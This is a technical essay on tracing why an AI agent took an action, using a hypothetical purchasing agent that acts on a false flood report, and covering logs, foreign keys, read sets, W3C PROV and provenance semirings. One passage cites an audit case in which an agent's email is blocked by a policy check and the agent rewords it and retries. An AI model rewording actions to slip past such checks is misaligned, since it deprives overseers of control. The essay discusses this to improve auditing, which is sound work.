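# Tracing why an AI agent acted: provenance beyond data dependencies

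## What an agent's log contains and what an auditor wants to know

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an operation and receives its result. Such agents query databases, send messages and make payments, and the software around the model usually keeps a log of the steps. Provenance is information about where a piece of data or an action came from and what produced it. For ordinary software, much of this information is in the code and in the data passed from one step to the next. But an agent's model may act because of something it read many steps earlier, and the data may contain no link between the two.

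In a hypothetical example, a wholesaler's purchasing agent has a standing instruction to keep product P in stock and may buy it from Vendor A or Vendor B. One morning the agent's model makes five tool calls. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out.

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_ticket(T7) | "Vendor A's plant is flooded" |
| 2 | check_stock(P) | 40 units in stock, 200 more on order O17 |
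| 3 | cancel_order(O17) | O17 cancelled |
| 4 | place_order(Vendor B, P, 200, euros) | O18 created |
| 5 | send_email(customer, "two-day delay") | sent |

Ticket T7 later turns out to be false. Somebody had confused two plants, and Vendor A can deliver as usual. Which of the agent's actions now need review?

O18 looks like a replacement for the cancelled order O17, but 40 units may have been too few anyway, in which case the wholesaler might want to keep the new order. The two days in the email could be Vendor B's longer delivery time, or the model could have guessed the figure from the word "flooded". The stock check changed nothing, and perhaps the agent makes one every morning. A reader can quickly form a view on all this from the five lines, but it is much harder to say what in the records supports that view.

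### The loop and its trace

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, makes tool calls. The software combines the user's request with its own instructions and sends the resulting text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

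A model's context is the text it receives for one decision, and it mostly grows from one decision to the next. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which saves computation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents that instructions, tool definitions, tool inputs and tool outputs all stay in the context from turn to turn in its own agent software. GitHub's *The agent loop* also describes the model receiving every earlier call and result each time. So when the wholesaler's model chose Vendor B in step 4, its context held the standing instruction, the text of T7, the stock figures and the confirmation of O17's cancellation. It also held the description of the email tool and whatever else the software had put there, and nothing in the loop marks which of these items affected the choice.

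The trace is the stored record of one run: instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results, in order. It can differ from the context the model received, because the software shortens the context when it approaches its maximum length. Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary. The company warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may get lost, and it lets developers archive the full transcript first. Codex replaces the old list of items with a shorter one that includes an encrypted item. If the software had shortened the context between steps 1 and 4, the model would have placed O18 based on a summary of T7, and an auditor reading the original ticket would not be reading the text the model used. A usable trace therefore has to preserve the context of each model call as well as the list of events.

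Codex also logs an item for the model's reasoning before a tool call. The item contains a summary that the customer's auditor can read and encrypted content that OpenAI's server can decrypt.

### What the database tables show

The wholesaler's database holds a second record of the same morning.

| Order | Vendor | Product | Quantity | Currency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O17 | Vendor A | P | 200 | USD | cancelled |
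| O18 | Vendor B | P | 200 | EUR | open |

| Ticket | Text |
|---|---|
| T7 | Vendor A's plant is flooded |

The vendor, product and currency columns of the orders table are foreign keys, which means each can hold only values that appear in a column of another table. Cockroach Labs, a database company, gives the example of orders that carry the number of an existing customer. The database enforces this rule. In PostgreSQL's tutorial, an attempt to store a weather reading for Berkeley fails because Berkeley isn't in the table of cities.

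O18's foreign keys point to the rows for Vendor B, product P and the euro. None points to ticket T7, or to O17, which any buyer would say O18 replaced. The database would have accepted O18 even if T7 had been deleted or no ticket had ever existed, and an auditor who queries it for every row that refers to T7 gets an empty list.

### Three things an auditor may ask

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 71 works on the subject in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. They distinguish three questions that auditors can easily confuse: what happened, what influenced the action, and what justifies it.

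A good trace records what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the returned data, so an auditor knows of the action but cannot reconstruct it. In another case, an agent sends an email after reading customer records. The log leaves out that a policy check blocked the first version, that the agent changed the wording and tried again, and that a person then approved it. Without those steps, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the policy or evaded it. Logs also need protection against later changes, which only two of the approaches surveyed in the paper provided. These are engineering problems, and solving them need not slow an agent much. In the paper's measurements, checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

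Even if the wholesaler has done all of that and its log is complete, an auditor still can't tell from the log whether the agent would have cancelled O17 if it had never read T7. Here, an action depends on an earlier input if the action would have been different, or less likely, had the input been different. We include "less likely" because a model's output is partly random, so the same context can lead to different actions. As Nian and colleagues point out, a trace records what each step did but not what the step relied on, so somebody has to infer the dependencies.

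Another relation, justification, holds when the content of one item is a good reason for a claim or an action, whether or not the item had any effect on the agent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action without supporting anything. T7 is such an item. Conversely, a stock of 40 units may be a good reason to buy more of product P even if the figure had no effect on the model. An auditor needs to know about influence to find the damage done by T7, and about justification to decide whether O18 may stand.

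Guidance for developers tends to call for records of both what an agent did and why. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) lists what an audit of a trading agent has to reconstruct: what the agent knew and retrieved, why it acted, who authorised the action, and whether the same inputs would produce it again. In its worked record of a trade, only the reason and the agent's stated confidence rely on the agent's own account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and tells developers to log the influence of retrieved information on decisions, in the same list as inputs and tool calls. Software can observe and record a tool call, but no comparable event occurs when a ticket such as T7 influences a decision. The software can log that T7 was in the context, or what the model wrote about it, but neither is a record of T7's influence.

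### A common vocabulary: W3C PROV

Most attempts to turn agent logs into something an auditor can query start from a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that issues technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of a thing as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent is whatever bears some responsibility, whether a person, an organisation or a piece of running software, so the word is wider here than in "AI agent". Activities *used* entities and *generated* new ones, and one entity may be *derived* from another. For the wholesaler, three of the statements might read:

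```
used(place_order, T7)
wasGeneratedBy(O18, place_order)
wasDerivedFrom(O18, T7)
```

If "place_order" covers both the model call and the resulting database write, the software can produce the "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" lines during the run, because T7 was in the context and O18 came out. Those two facts are not enough to establish the "wasDerivedFrom" line, which also requires that T7 influenced O18. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and generated the painting, but one would not normally say the painting was derived from that paint. The standard does not define when such influence has occurred, and treats derivation as "determined by unspecified means". One could test the canvas for the pigment, but O18 is a row of six values that would look the same whether or not the ticket influenced it.

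PROV has a general relation named "wasInfluencedBy", but it is weaker than its name suggests. Under the inference rules in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013), every "used" statement implies an influence statement. In this sense, placing O18 was influenced by T7, and just as much by the description of the email tool if the log lists that as an input.

An auditor also can't trace influence just by following the arrows from one activity to the next. PROV writes "wasInformedBy" between two activities when one used something that the other generated, and De Nies shows that this relation is not transitive. A long activity may give something to a second activity early on and receive something from a third only after the second has finished, in which case nothing can have passed from the third to the second. If a log treated a whole day of purchasing as a single activity, orders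 from the morning could appear downstream of a ticket from the afternoon. Logging each model call separately avoids this mistake. In the wholesaler's run, the ticket came first, so the order of events doesn't rule out any influence.

### PROV-AGENT and the limits of the graph

The 2013 standard has no specific terms for a prompt or a model's reply. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It makes the AI agent a subclass of PROV's agent and treats each tool run and model call as an activity. The graph links each model call to the prompt and model it used and to the response it generated. It also stores the model's name, provider and settings, and attributes the response to the AI agent. When a tool run relied on a model call, a "wasInformedBy" link joins the two. Once programmers add a marker line above a tool's code and wrap the model in a recording layer, the software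 captures inputs, outputs, prompts and responses automatically.

Souza and colleagues' test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. For each layer, a physics model computes the consequences of several control options, a scoring routine rates them, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next layer's decision, so the effects of a single bad choice can spread through the whole component. The live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development, and they ran their queries on a workflow that mimics the real one. One query retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising decision. Another follows the graph backward from a faulty decision to the sensor data to find the source of the error, and forward to every later result to find its consequences.

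The wholesaler has this problem, so we can try the forward query there. The text of T7 was in the context of every model call after step 1. The foreign keys returned nothing, but if the graph lists each earlier result as an input to the next prompt, the forward query returns the stock check, the cancellation, O18 and the email, which is everything the agent did after reading the ticket. The extra results probably do little harm in the printer workflow, because its prompts are structured around a few scores and earlier decisions. But Bolin mentions that a coding agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and a list of everything that came later would hardly narrow that search.

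*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for links. It rebuilds a graph from an ordinary chronological log and draws a firm link only where a later call repeats an identifier, such as a file name or a storage number, from an earlier result. It keeps looser matches, such as shared terms or values, as candidates. On the wholesaler's log, the strict rule would connect the stock check to the cancellation because the identifier O17 appears in both. It would leave out the ticket because no later call repeats anything from it. *AGENTTRAILS* is a prototype, and its evaluation, which began with 234 hand-marked dependencies in ten traces, was still under way. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) uses a similar rule and states that its links record the reuse of a value, "not demonstrated causal dependency".

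Wang and colleagues propose labelling every link in such a graph by its origin. A link may be recorded by the software around the model during the run, inferred afterwards by a person or a test, or declared by the agent itself, for instance by citing a source. The software can record what an activity used and generated. It can also record that a ticket started a run, if it is built to start one whenever a ticket arrives. Whether T7 influenced the choice of Vendor B always has to be inferred. Adding a "reason" column to the orders table for the agent to fill in would not change that, because each entry would be a declared link.

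The wholesaler's auditor can tell from the log that T7 was in the context and that the agent placed O18 afterwards. What further evidence would show that the agent placed O18 because of T7, and how far could the auditor rely on it?

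## Foreign keys and read sets as evidence of dependence

The wholesaler's auditor can start with links already in the database or the log. These are easy to collect and require no guessing about the model. The simplest are foreign keys.

### What a foreign key guarantees

A foreign key restricts the states a database may be in. Each foreign key value must occur in the referenced column of the other table. *LLM-FK* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also requires that no two rows have the same value in that column, so each reference picks out exactly one row. O18 meets both conditions for its vendor because the vendors table has exactly one row for Vendor B.

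The database checks both conditions against the tables as they stand, regardless of when or why the rows were written, so any history that produces the same tables will pass. The PostgreSQL Wiki's *Referential Integrity Tutorial* (2000) describes keys that a transaction (a group of reads and writes that the database treats as a unit) may violate, provided it corrects the violation before it ends. With such a key, a program could insert O18 first and then Vendor B, and nobody could tell the order from the finished tables.

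Keys may also be missing where they belong. Tang and colleagues note that real databases often lack them because the schema has changed, the data came from an older system, or somebody left them out to save time on each write. Matching values alone can't restore them. For example, the values in a column of quantities from 1 to 500 can all appear in an unrelated column of vendor numbers from 1 to 500. Tang and colleagues therefore use language models to judge which keys are likely from column names, statistics and sample rows. On five test databases, their system scored above 93% on F1, which combines the share of true keys found with the share of proposed keys that are true. So the structural links in an old database may themselves be partly inferred.

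### Four cases

Suppose the agent later pays Vendor B for the new order, and the database stores payment Y1 with a foreign key to O18. A decision about one record may or may not have depended on another, whether or not a key links them.

| Records | Foreign key | Decision dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Y1 and order O18 | yes | yes |
| O18 and the euro's row in the currencies table | yes | no |
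| O18 and ticket T7 | no | yes, if the flood report made the model switch vendors |
| O18 and an unread ticket about an office printer | no | no |

The payment depended on order O18, because without it there would have been nothing to pay. But a buyer knows this from how companies work, and the foreign key adds little. The key would have been just as valid if the agent had paid twice or paid a fraudulent invoice that quoted O18's number.

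The success of order O18 did depend on the euro's row in the currencies table, because the database would have refused the order without it. But the refusal would have come after the model chose euros. The model presumably chose them because Vendor B charges in euros, and it would have made the same tool call whatever the currencies table contained. An auditor who looks only at the schema can't distinguish this case from the payment, because both involve a column whose values must occur in another table.

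A key can still be evidence that an agent created or read a record. O18 is an arbitrary number, so an agent that writes it into a payment must have got it from somewhere, most likely by creating or reading the order. The word "euro" is not similar evidence, because any model could produce it unprompted. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the value would have been to guess, which the database doesn't record.

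### Missing rows, totals and cancelled orders

Some decisions depend on a search that returned nothing, which a foreign key can't record because there is no row for it to reference. Before placing O18, the agent might have searched for open orders with Vendor B, found none and gone ahead. If it had found one, it might have stopped.

Database researchers call a version of this problem a phantom, meaning a row that appears after a search and would have matched it. *CoAgent* (2026) gives an example with two agents. Agent A is repairing three wrong settings, one of which is a faulty software image for a service called geo. Meanwhile, agent B has read the faulty value and created a second service, geo-canary, with the same image. A repairs its three settings but misses geo-canary, which didn't exist when A worked out what needed repair. Checking the records A had read for changes would not reveal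 the copy, because the copy is in a new record that A never read.

Totals cause a similar problem. The figure of 40 units in stock may be the sum of thousands of deliveries and sales, and no single row contains it. A key could point to the row for product P, but that row would not change even if the stock fell to zero.

O17 at least has a row that a foreign key can refer to. Suppose the orders table had a "replaces" column, in which O18's entry was O17. O18 was placed because O17 had been cancelled, but the key would require only that O17's row exist, whatever its status. By default, according to the PostgreSQL Wiki, nobody can delete a row while another row refers to it. If a clerk reinstated O17, however, the database would raise no error, and the wholesaler would have 400 units on the way.

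Orogat (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, makes a related complaint about databases as long-term memory for agents. Databases can pass on a change, for example by running a rule whenever a certain event occurs and a condition holds, but Orogat calls the resulting updates "referential, not content-aware". In Orogat's example, the deadline of a website project moves from March 15 to April 20, and nothing triggers a review of the milestones planned around the old date. Likewise, if the helpdesk corrected the text of T7 to name a different vendor, the ticket would keep its number and every key pointing to it would still be valid.

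A programmer could, however, write a database rule that flags an order for review whenever the text of its ticket changes, but the rule would need to know which orders belong to which ticket. Orogat's prototype, MemState, stores two kinds of link for this purpose. An "extension" link joins topics where a change to one may require a change to the other, and an "association" link joins topics that are merely related. When a field changes, a rule marks the topics at the other end of its extension links for review. In the wholesaler's case, a change to T7 would mark O18 for review if somebody had drawn an extension link from T7 to O18. Orogat presents MemState as a demonstration of feasibility and leaves open how reliably a system could draw such links.

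### Read sets

Databases use a stronger notion of dependence to keep simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other. A transaction's read set is the set of records it read, and its write set is the set of records it wrote. Transaction B depends on transaction A if B read something that A wrote. A database can use these and similar links to check whether running the transactions one at a time, in some order, would have given the same result. If so, their history is serializable.

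Somebody at the wholesaler wrote T7, and the agent read it and then wrote O18. The read set therefore contains the link that the foreign keys missed, but only if the whole run counts as one transaction. If each tool call is its own transaction, T7 is in the read set of step 1, which wrote nothing. Step 4 wrote O18, but its read set contains only the rows the database needed to check the new row, which are the entries for Vendor B, product P and the euro. O18's foreign keys already point to those three rows.

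The model's context connects step 1 to step 4. A read set for an agent's decision must therefore include everything that has entered the context since the run began, and the software must keep that set up to date for much longer than a database normally would. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that database theory assumes locked records or a fixed snapshot for the length of an operation. A model may take many seconds to produce its output, and other agents keep writing in the meantime. The paper calls the resulting fault "stale generation". It occurs when one agent reads a record at r1 and writes its result at w1, a second agent writes to the record at w2 with a value different from the one the first agent read, and r1 < w2 < w1. The definition does not require the record to have affected the first agent's output.

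### S-Bus: read sets from web traffic

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) rebuilds read sets from the requests that agents send. Several agents share versioned text documents, which they fetch from a server over HTTP. The server records which documents each agent fetched and which versions it received. When an agent submits a change to its own document, the server checks whether the other documents it fetched are still current. If any of them is out of date, the server refuses the change, and the agent has to read again and redo its work. Agents never declare what they have read and need no extra code.

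In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in the web framework Django. Two of them read a database description that names PostgreSQL. A third then changes the description to SQLite, and the first two submit a migration script and tests written for PostgreSQL. No agent has overwritten another's work, so a check on write sets alone would not detect the problem. S-Bus rejects both submissions because the two agents read version 3 of the description and the server now holds version 4.

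Khan tested this on a planning task in which four agents designed a data pipeline, each responsible for one component. With the check off, 590 of 639 submitted changes came from agents whose last recorded version of some other component was out of date, compared with none of 638 with the check on. In another test, which produced 427,308 conflicts, S-Bus never accepted an outdated change, and neither did PostgreSQL or Redis behind the same interface. The check itself is standard database practice, to which S-Bus adds the automatic read set.

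Khan ran 600 further trials, half with the check and half without, in which each agent wrote to its own document. A language model acting as judge rated the combined output coherent in every trial. This suggests that agents can read outdated material and still produce work that fits together, in which case an auditor can't infer harm from the link in the read set. The evidence is thin, because nobody had compared this judge's ratings with human ones, and a judge that passes everything may be lenient.

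The server can record when an agent requests a document but not when the agent uses it. An agent that fetched a document in step 5 may rely on it again in step 12 without another request, because the text is still in its context. To estimate how common this is, Khan searched the output of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the names of shared documents over 8,400 steps of programming work. Of the reads counted this way, 73.9% had no matching request within the step. The figure ranged from 51% to 84% depending on the type of task.

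S-Bus covers many of these hidden reads by keeping each agent's list for the whole session, so the request from step 5 is still there in step 12. In a further experiment, the session lists contained 99.8% of the documents that agents reported using. However, many such claims are wrong. In a sample from a related experiment, a language-model judge rejected 32% of the claimed uses and a human annotator rejected 49%. The 99.8% figure also excludes documents that influenced an agent but did not appear in its report.

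Searching the output for names doesn't solve the problem, because it picks up a document that the agent mentions only to reject it and misses one that the agent describes in other words. The search found just 7% of the uses that agents reported. A second language model, GPT-4o, read the same output and found 59%. But GPT-4o's verdicts are inferred links, and read sets were attractive because the software could record them without inference. S-Bus also tracks documents by name and keeps no record of search conditions, so Khan lists phantoms among the faults S-Bus permits. The agent's empty search for open orders with Vendor B would leave nothing on the list to check.

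### AgentTrails: links from a finished log

*AGENTTRAILS*, the prototype by Wu and colleagues, is meant for the common situation where an auditor has only the log and no server that recorded the requests. Its firm links, which need a repeated identifier, work well where the agent's steps pass data to one another. Wu and colleagues give the example of a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The calculations are hard to follow in the chronological log, but the graph shows several physical constants feeding into one intermediate result, which feeds into two energy shifts, and those give the final frequency. Each step needs the numbers from the step before, so the links correspond closely to what the answer depended on.

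The wholesaler's log has fewer such handovers. The looser matching would find the number 200 in both the stock check and the call that placed O18, and it might also pick up the word "Vendor" in both T7 and that call. Both matches would become candidates, and a language model would then propose changes to the draft graph. The software accepts a proposal only if it refers to existing items, fits the format of the graph and doesn't run backward in time. These conditions exclude malformed links, but a false link can still meet them. A link from T7 to O18 would pass, and so would a link from the office printer ticket if the agent had read it that morning. Wu and colleagues do distinguish links by origin, so an auditor can see which ones rest on an exact match and which came from the model.

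They acknowledge that no ground-truth benchmark exists for checking the reconstructed graphs. They describe the early results on their own hand-marked traces as promising but give no scores. Marking by hand can settle whether the file opened in step 9 was the one written in step 3, but for T7 and O18 an annotator would have the same five lines as the auditor and would also have to guess.

### Everything the model received

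He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, avoid the guess by recording all of the inputs. Their agent has no direct access to data. Trusted software fetches everything for it and writes a token for each value it passes to the model. The token records the kind of dependency, the record or search it concerns, the exact value the model received, and a rule for checking whether that value is still valid. Their running example is also a purchasing agent, so the scheme carries over easily to the wholesaler:

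| Kind of dependency | Example | The dependency still holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Row | O17 has the status "cancelled" | the status is the same |
| Predicate (a search condition) | no open orders with Vendor B | the search still finds none |
| Aggregate | 40 units of P in stock | the total is still 40 |
| Evidence | T7 reports a flood | the text is the same and the helpdesk hasn't withdrawn it |
| Policy | keep P in stock | the same version is in force |
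| Belief | a stored note that Vendor B delivers in two days | the note is the same |

The record now covers the empty search and the stock total, which foreign keys could not cover. For outside documents, He and Yu use two tokens, one for the content and one for the document's status. A vendor's certificate may stay exactly the same after its issuer revokes it, so a check of the content alone would miss the revocation. If the software summarises a document, the summary's token can be traced to the original.

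When the agent proposes O18, a gate locks the relevant records, looks up the current value behind every token and compares it with what the model received. The gate commits the order only if everything matches, and it keeps the locks until the order is safely stored. Outside sources such as the certificate's issuer must guarantee their values for the same period. He and Yu call the resulting property Cognitive Serializability, which means that the committed actions could have run one at a time and that, for each action, there was a moment when every value given to the model still held. The model cannot shorten the list of tokens because the software writes it, so T7 is on the list even if the model's proposal doesn't mention it.

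A second, looser mode commits the order even if its inputs have changed, as long as the current values, taken together, make the order acceptable under a rule fixed in advance.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 28 scripted histories, running each 100 times. Seven concerned the inputs, such as a policy that changes while the agent is working. The others covered matters such as tampering, lost replies and duplicate submissions. PostgreSQL at its strictest isolation setting accepted every order whose certificate, policy or approval had changed, because it monitors none of them. He and Yu report that their gate handled all 28 histories as specified. It added a mean of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit, which is negligible compared with the mean of 1.4 seconds the simulated agents spent reasoning.

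One of the 28 results can't be correct as printed. In that test, an order of 60 plus the company's existing commitments (its exposure) must not exceed a cap. The exposure rises from 20 to 45 while the cap falls from 100 to 80, so the total is 105 against a limit of 80. When He and Yu explain the design, they use the same figures as an example of an order the gate must refuse. In the results, the looser mode accepts the order every time, and they score this as correct, stating that 60 + 45 is at most 80. Either the table misreports the test or the gate let through an order that was over the limit. The strict mode refused the order, so the error doesn't affect its result.

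When He and Yu changed the inputs of 20% of transactions, the strict mode committed 80.1% of all orders and the looser mode 92.8%. By their count, nearly two thirds of the orders the strict mode refused were still acceptable under current policy. The same caution applies here, because this comparison concerns only justification, meaning whether an order may stand. The model might have chosen differently on the new figures, and He and Yu make clear that the looser mode does not establish whether it would have.

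In the strict mode, too, the paper describes the tokens only as a "conservative superset" and doesn't claim to identify which inputs influenced the model. The scheme also leaves out what the model learned in training. If the two-day delay in the customer's email came from the model's general idea of delivery times, there would be no token for it.

### Too few links or too many

In the wholesaler's case, the strict gate would have let O18 through, because nobody had corrected T7 by the time the agent placed the order. The auditor could still use the stored tokens afterward to find every committed action whose list included T7. As with the PROV graph, the results would include everything the agent changed after reading the ticket, but they would exclude orders by other agents that had received neither the ticket nor anything derived from it. A complete read set justifies excluding those orders,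 since an action can't have depended on a report that never reached the model by any route.

It is much weaker at showing that an action did depend on something. O18's list includes T7, the stock figure and the standing instruction, without distinguishing them by importance. If one sale had reduced the stock from 40 units to 39 while the model was choosing a vendor, the strict gate would have refused O18, just as it would have if the helpdesk had withdrawn the flood report, though few buyers would consider the two changes equally serious.

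*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) gives some idea of how many surplus links to expect, though it studies programs simpler than agents. These programs insert pieces of text into a prompt and pass the model's reply to a security-sensitive operation. Reviewers judged, for each piece, whether an attacker who controlled it could affect what reached that operation. A rule that always answers yes would be right for only 31.2% of the pieces. Because the reviewers judged whether a piece could have an effect, the share of inputs that do affect a particular run may well be lower, especially for an agent with hundreds of earlier results in its context.

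Security engineers often accept such a rule anyway. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) marks each model response with the labels of every message and tool description in the context, and notes that this may be "overly conservative". An extra link there blocks a harmless action, while a missing one may let an attack succeed. For an auditor, the harms from the two errors are more evenly balanced. An extra link could lead to the reversal of an order that had nothing to do with the flood, which would cancel a contract with Vendor B and might leave a shelf empty.

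*Agentic Transaction* (2026) argues that agents need isolation from one another's "semantic dependencies" as well as from conflicting reads and writes. It suggests training a language model to predict how strictly to separate agents on each task. Those predictions could be too strict or too loose, and an auditor would need an independent way to check them.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions another approach, by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify the messages that seem to influence a response and then have the model generate the response again from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the old one, and its read set is shorter because the model did not receive the other messages the second time. For the wholesaler, this would mean asking the model to choose a vendor with perhaps only the standing instruction, T7 and the stock figures in its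 context. But the software would have to do this before the order went out, and the wholesaler's auditor is examining an order that an agent has already placed with everything in its context.

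## Provenance semirings: how a database explains a query result

A read set lists the inputs to O18 but not how they combined to produce it. Database researchers have studied the same problem for queries since the late 1990s. A query may read a million rows to produce one, and a user who doubts that row wants to know which inputs produced it and whether the query would still return it without some of them. For many queries, a database can calculate exact answers to both questions.

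Suppose the wholesaler had not left the choice of vendor to a model, and a programmer had written it as a query with two rules:

```
switch_to(V) if down(A) and certified(V) and supplies(V, P)
switch_to(V) if manager_ordered(V)
```

V stands for any vendor. Each of the four relevant database rows gets a one-letter label. The example now also includes a manager's note that may have been an instruction to use Vendor B.

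| Label | Row | Source |
|---|---|---|
| t | Vendor A is down | ticket T7 |
| c | Vendor B is certified | certificate register |
| s | Vendor B supplies P | Vendor B's catalogue |
| m | A manager ordered a switch to Vendor B | the note |

The query returns a single row, Vendor B.

### Lineage, witnesses and copies

The oldest of the standard explanations is lineage, the set of input rows that contributed to a result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) credits the formal definition to Cui, Widom and Wiener. For a single database operation, the lineage of a result row is the largest set of input rows for which the operation returns only that row and every input row helps to produce it. For a query with several operations, the database works backward through them one at a time. The lineage of "Vendor B" is {t, c, s, m}.

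Lineage is more precise than a read set because it leaves out rows that the query read and discarded, but it is still only a list. *Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021) gives the example of a query for the names of all students and teachers who drink more than one cup of coffee a day. The result includes "Peter", whose lineage contains two rows, one for a student named Peter and one for a teacher with the same name. If somebody deletes the student's row, "Peter" stays in the result because either row is enough to produce it, but you can't tell this from the lineage alone.

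*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced two notions that are more precise. The first, why-provenance, is based on witnesses, which are sets of input rows that are enough by themselves to produce the result. Adding irrelevant rows to a witness gives another witness, so the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database. Why-provenance therefore keeps only the sets that the query itself puts together when it derives the result. For "Vendor B" these are {t, c, s} and {m}. Cheney and colleagues prove that every witness left out contains one of the sets kept, so no information is lost.

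The second notion, where-provenance, identifies the places from which the query copied a single value. The value "Vendor B" in the result comes from the vendor column of the certificate register, the catalogue and the manager's order, not from row t, which mentions only Vendor A. Cheney and colleagues show that the lineage includes every row from which a query copies a value, and can also include rows that supply no value.

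Row t is such a row, which explains why the strict rule in *AGENTTRAILS*, which searches for repeated identifiers, left out the ticket. A flood report that changes the choice of vendor belongs to the why-provenance of the new order, but a search for copied values will miss it, even in a plain database query.

### Labels that add and multiply

Why-provenance separates the two routes to Vendor B, but it doesn't record how many times the query used a row, or how many ways it derived the result from the same set of rows. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) proposed a fuller record called how-provenance. They had noticed that several kinds of database attach an annotation to each row (a count of copies, a logical condition, a probability event or a set of sources), and that queries combine these annotations in nearly the same way in every case. They asked what the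 annotations have in common.

Their answer was the commutative semiring. This is a set K with two operations, + and ·, and two special elements, 0 and 1, that obey these laws:

- a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and a + 0 = a
- a · b = b · a, (a · b) · c = a · (b · c), and a · 1 = a
- a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c
- a · 0 = 0

The whole numbers from 0 upward are one example. A semiring need not have subtraction or division.

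In an annotated relation, every possible row has a label from K. Rows that are absent from the table have the label 0. A query then computes labels along with rows:

- A join, which combines rows from two tables, multiplies their labels.
- A union, which merges two tables, adds the labels of identical rows.
- A projection, which drops columns, adds the labels of rows that have become identical.
- A selection multiplies a row's label by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it doesn't.

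The semiring laws are needed because database software constantly rearranges queries to make them faster, for instance by changing the order of joins. Green and colleagues prove that the usual rearrangements leave the labels unchanged if and only if the labels form a commutative semiring.

In the wholesaler's query, the first rule joins three rows. Joining "Vendor A is down" with "Vendor B is certified" gives t · c, and joining the result with "Vendor B supplies P" gives t · c · s. The second rule gives m. Both rules produce the row "Vendor B", so the union adds their labels:

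t · c · s + m

Multiplication stands for joint use and addition for alternative use. The symbols t, c, s and m are variables, and the expression is an ordinary polynomial with whole-number coefficients. An auditor can replace the variables with different kinds of label, depending on the question.

| Question | Meaning of + | Meaning of · | Value of t · c · s + m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the result hold? | or | and | true |
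| How many derivations are there? | plus | times | 1 · 1 · 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Which rows contributed? (lineage) | union of sets | union of sets | {t, c, s, m} |
| Which sets of rows are enough? (why-provenance) | union of collections | merge every set from one side with every set from the other | {t, c, s} and {m} |
| How confident is the best derivation? | larger of the two | times | 0.54 |
| How quickly could somebody confirm it? | smaller of the two | plus | 45 minutes |

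Lineage uses the same operation for + and ·, apart from special treatment of absent rows, and that is why it can't separate joint reasons from alternative ones. (Green and colleagues wrote "why-provenance" in 2007 for what researchers now call lineage.)

For the confidence score, let t = 0.6, c = 0.9, s = 1 and m = 0.3. The first rule gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.54 and the second gives 0.3, so the score is the larger value, 0.54. If the helpdesk withdraws T7, t becomes 0. The first rule then gives 0, and the score falls to 0.3, the confidence in the manager's note alone.

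The last row of the table works the same way. If confirming the four rows takes 30, 10, 5 and 60 minutes respectively, the first route takes 45 minutes and the second takes 60, so an auditor short of time should call Vendor A before looking for the manager.

*Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (Grädel and Tannen, 2019) uses this arithmetic of maxima and products for confidence scores. The result is not the probability that the switch was warranted. If the numbers were independent probabilities, the chance that at least one route holds would be 1 − (1 − 0.54) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.678. That formula works only because the two routes share no row. Cheney and colleagues give an example from Trio, a database system for uncertain data, in which a travel agency's entry (probability 0.7) combines with either of two tours (0.6 and 0.5). The correct probability is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, where 0.8 is the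 chance that at least one tour entry is right. Treating the two combinations as independent would give about 0.62, but both fail if the agency's entry is wrong.

A database can get the probability right by first computing the logical formula and then the formula's probability. But computing exact probabilities this way is #P-hard in general (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025, *ProvSQL*), so nobody knows of a method that is fast for every query, or expects to find one.

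### Squares and coefficients

The polynomial for Vendor B has no exponents and no coefficients above 1, because the query never uses a row twice. Suppose a cautious buyer now insists on two reports before the wholesaler treats a vendor as down, and the programmer writes:

```
down(V) if report(X, V) and report(Y, V)
```

This is a self-join, a query that joins a table with itself. It mistakenly allows X and Y to be the same ticket. If T7 is the only report, the query pairs it with itself and returns Vendor A as down, with the label t · t = t².

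The exponent reveals the mistake because it shows that the rule used the same ticket twice. Why-provenance would give only the set {t}, as it would for a rule that required a single report.

If a second ticket with the label u also reports the flood, the query finds four pairs:

t · t + t · u + u · t + u · u = t² + 2tu + u²

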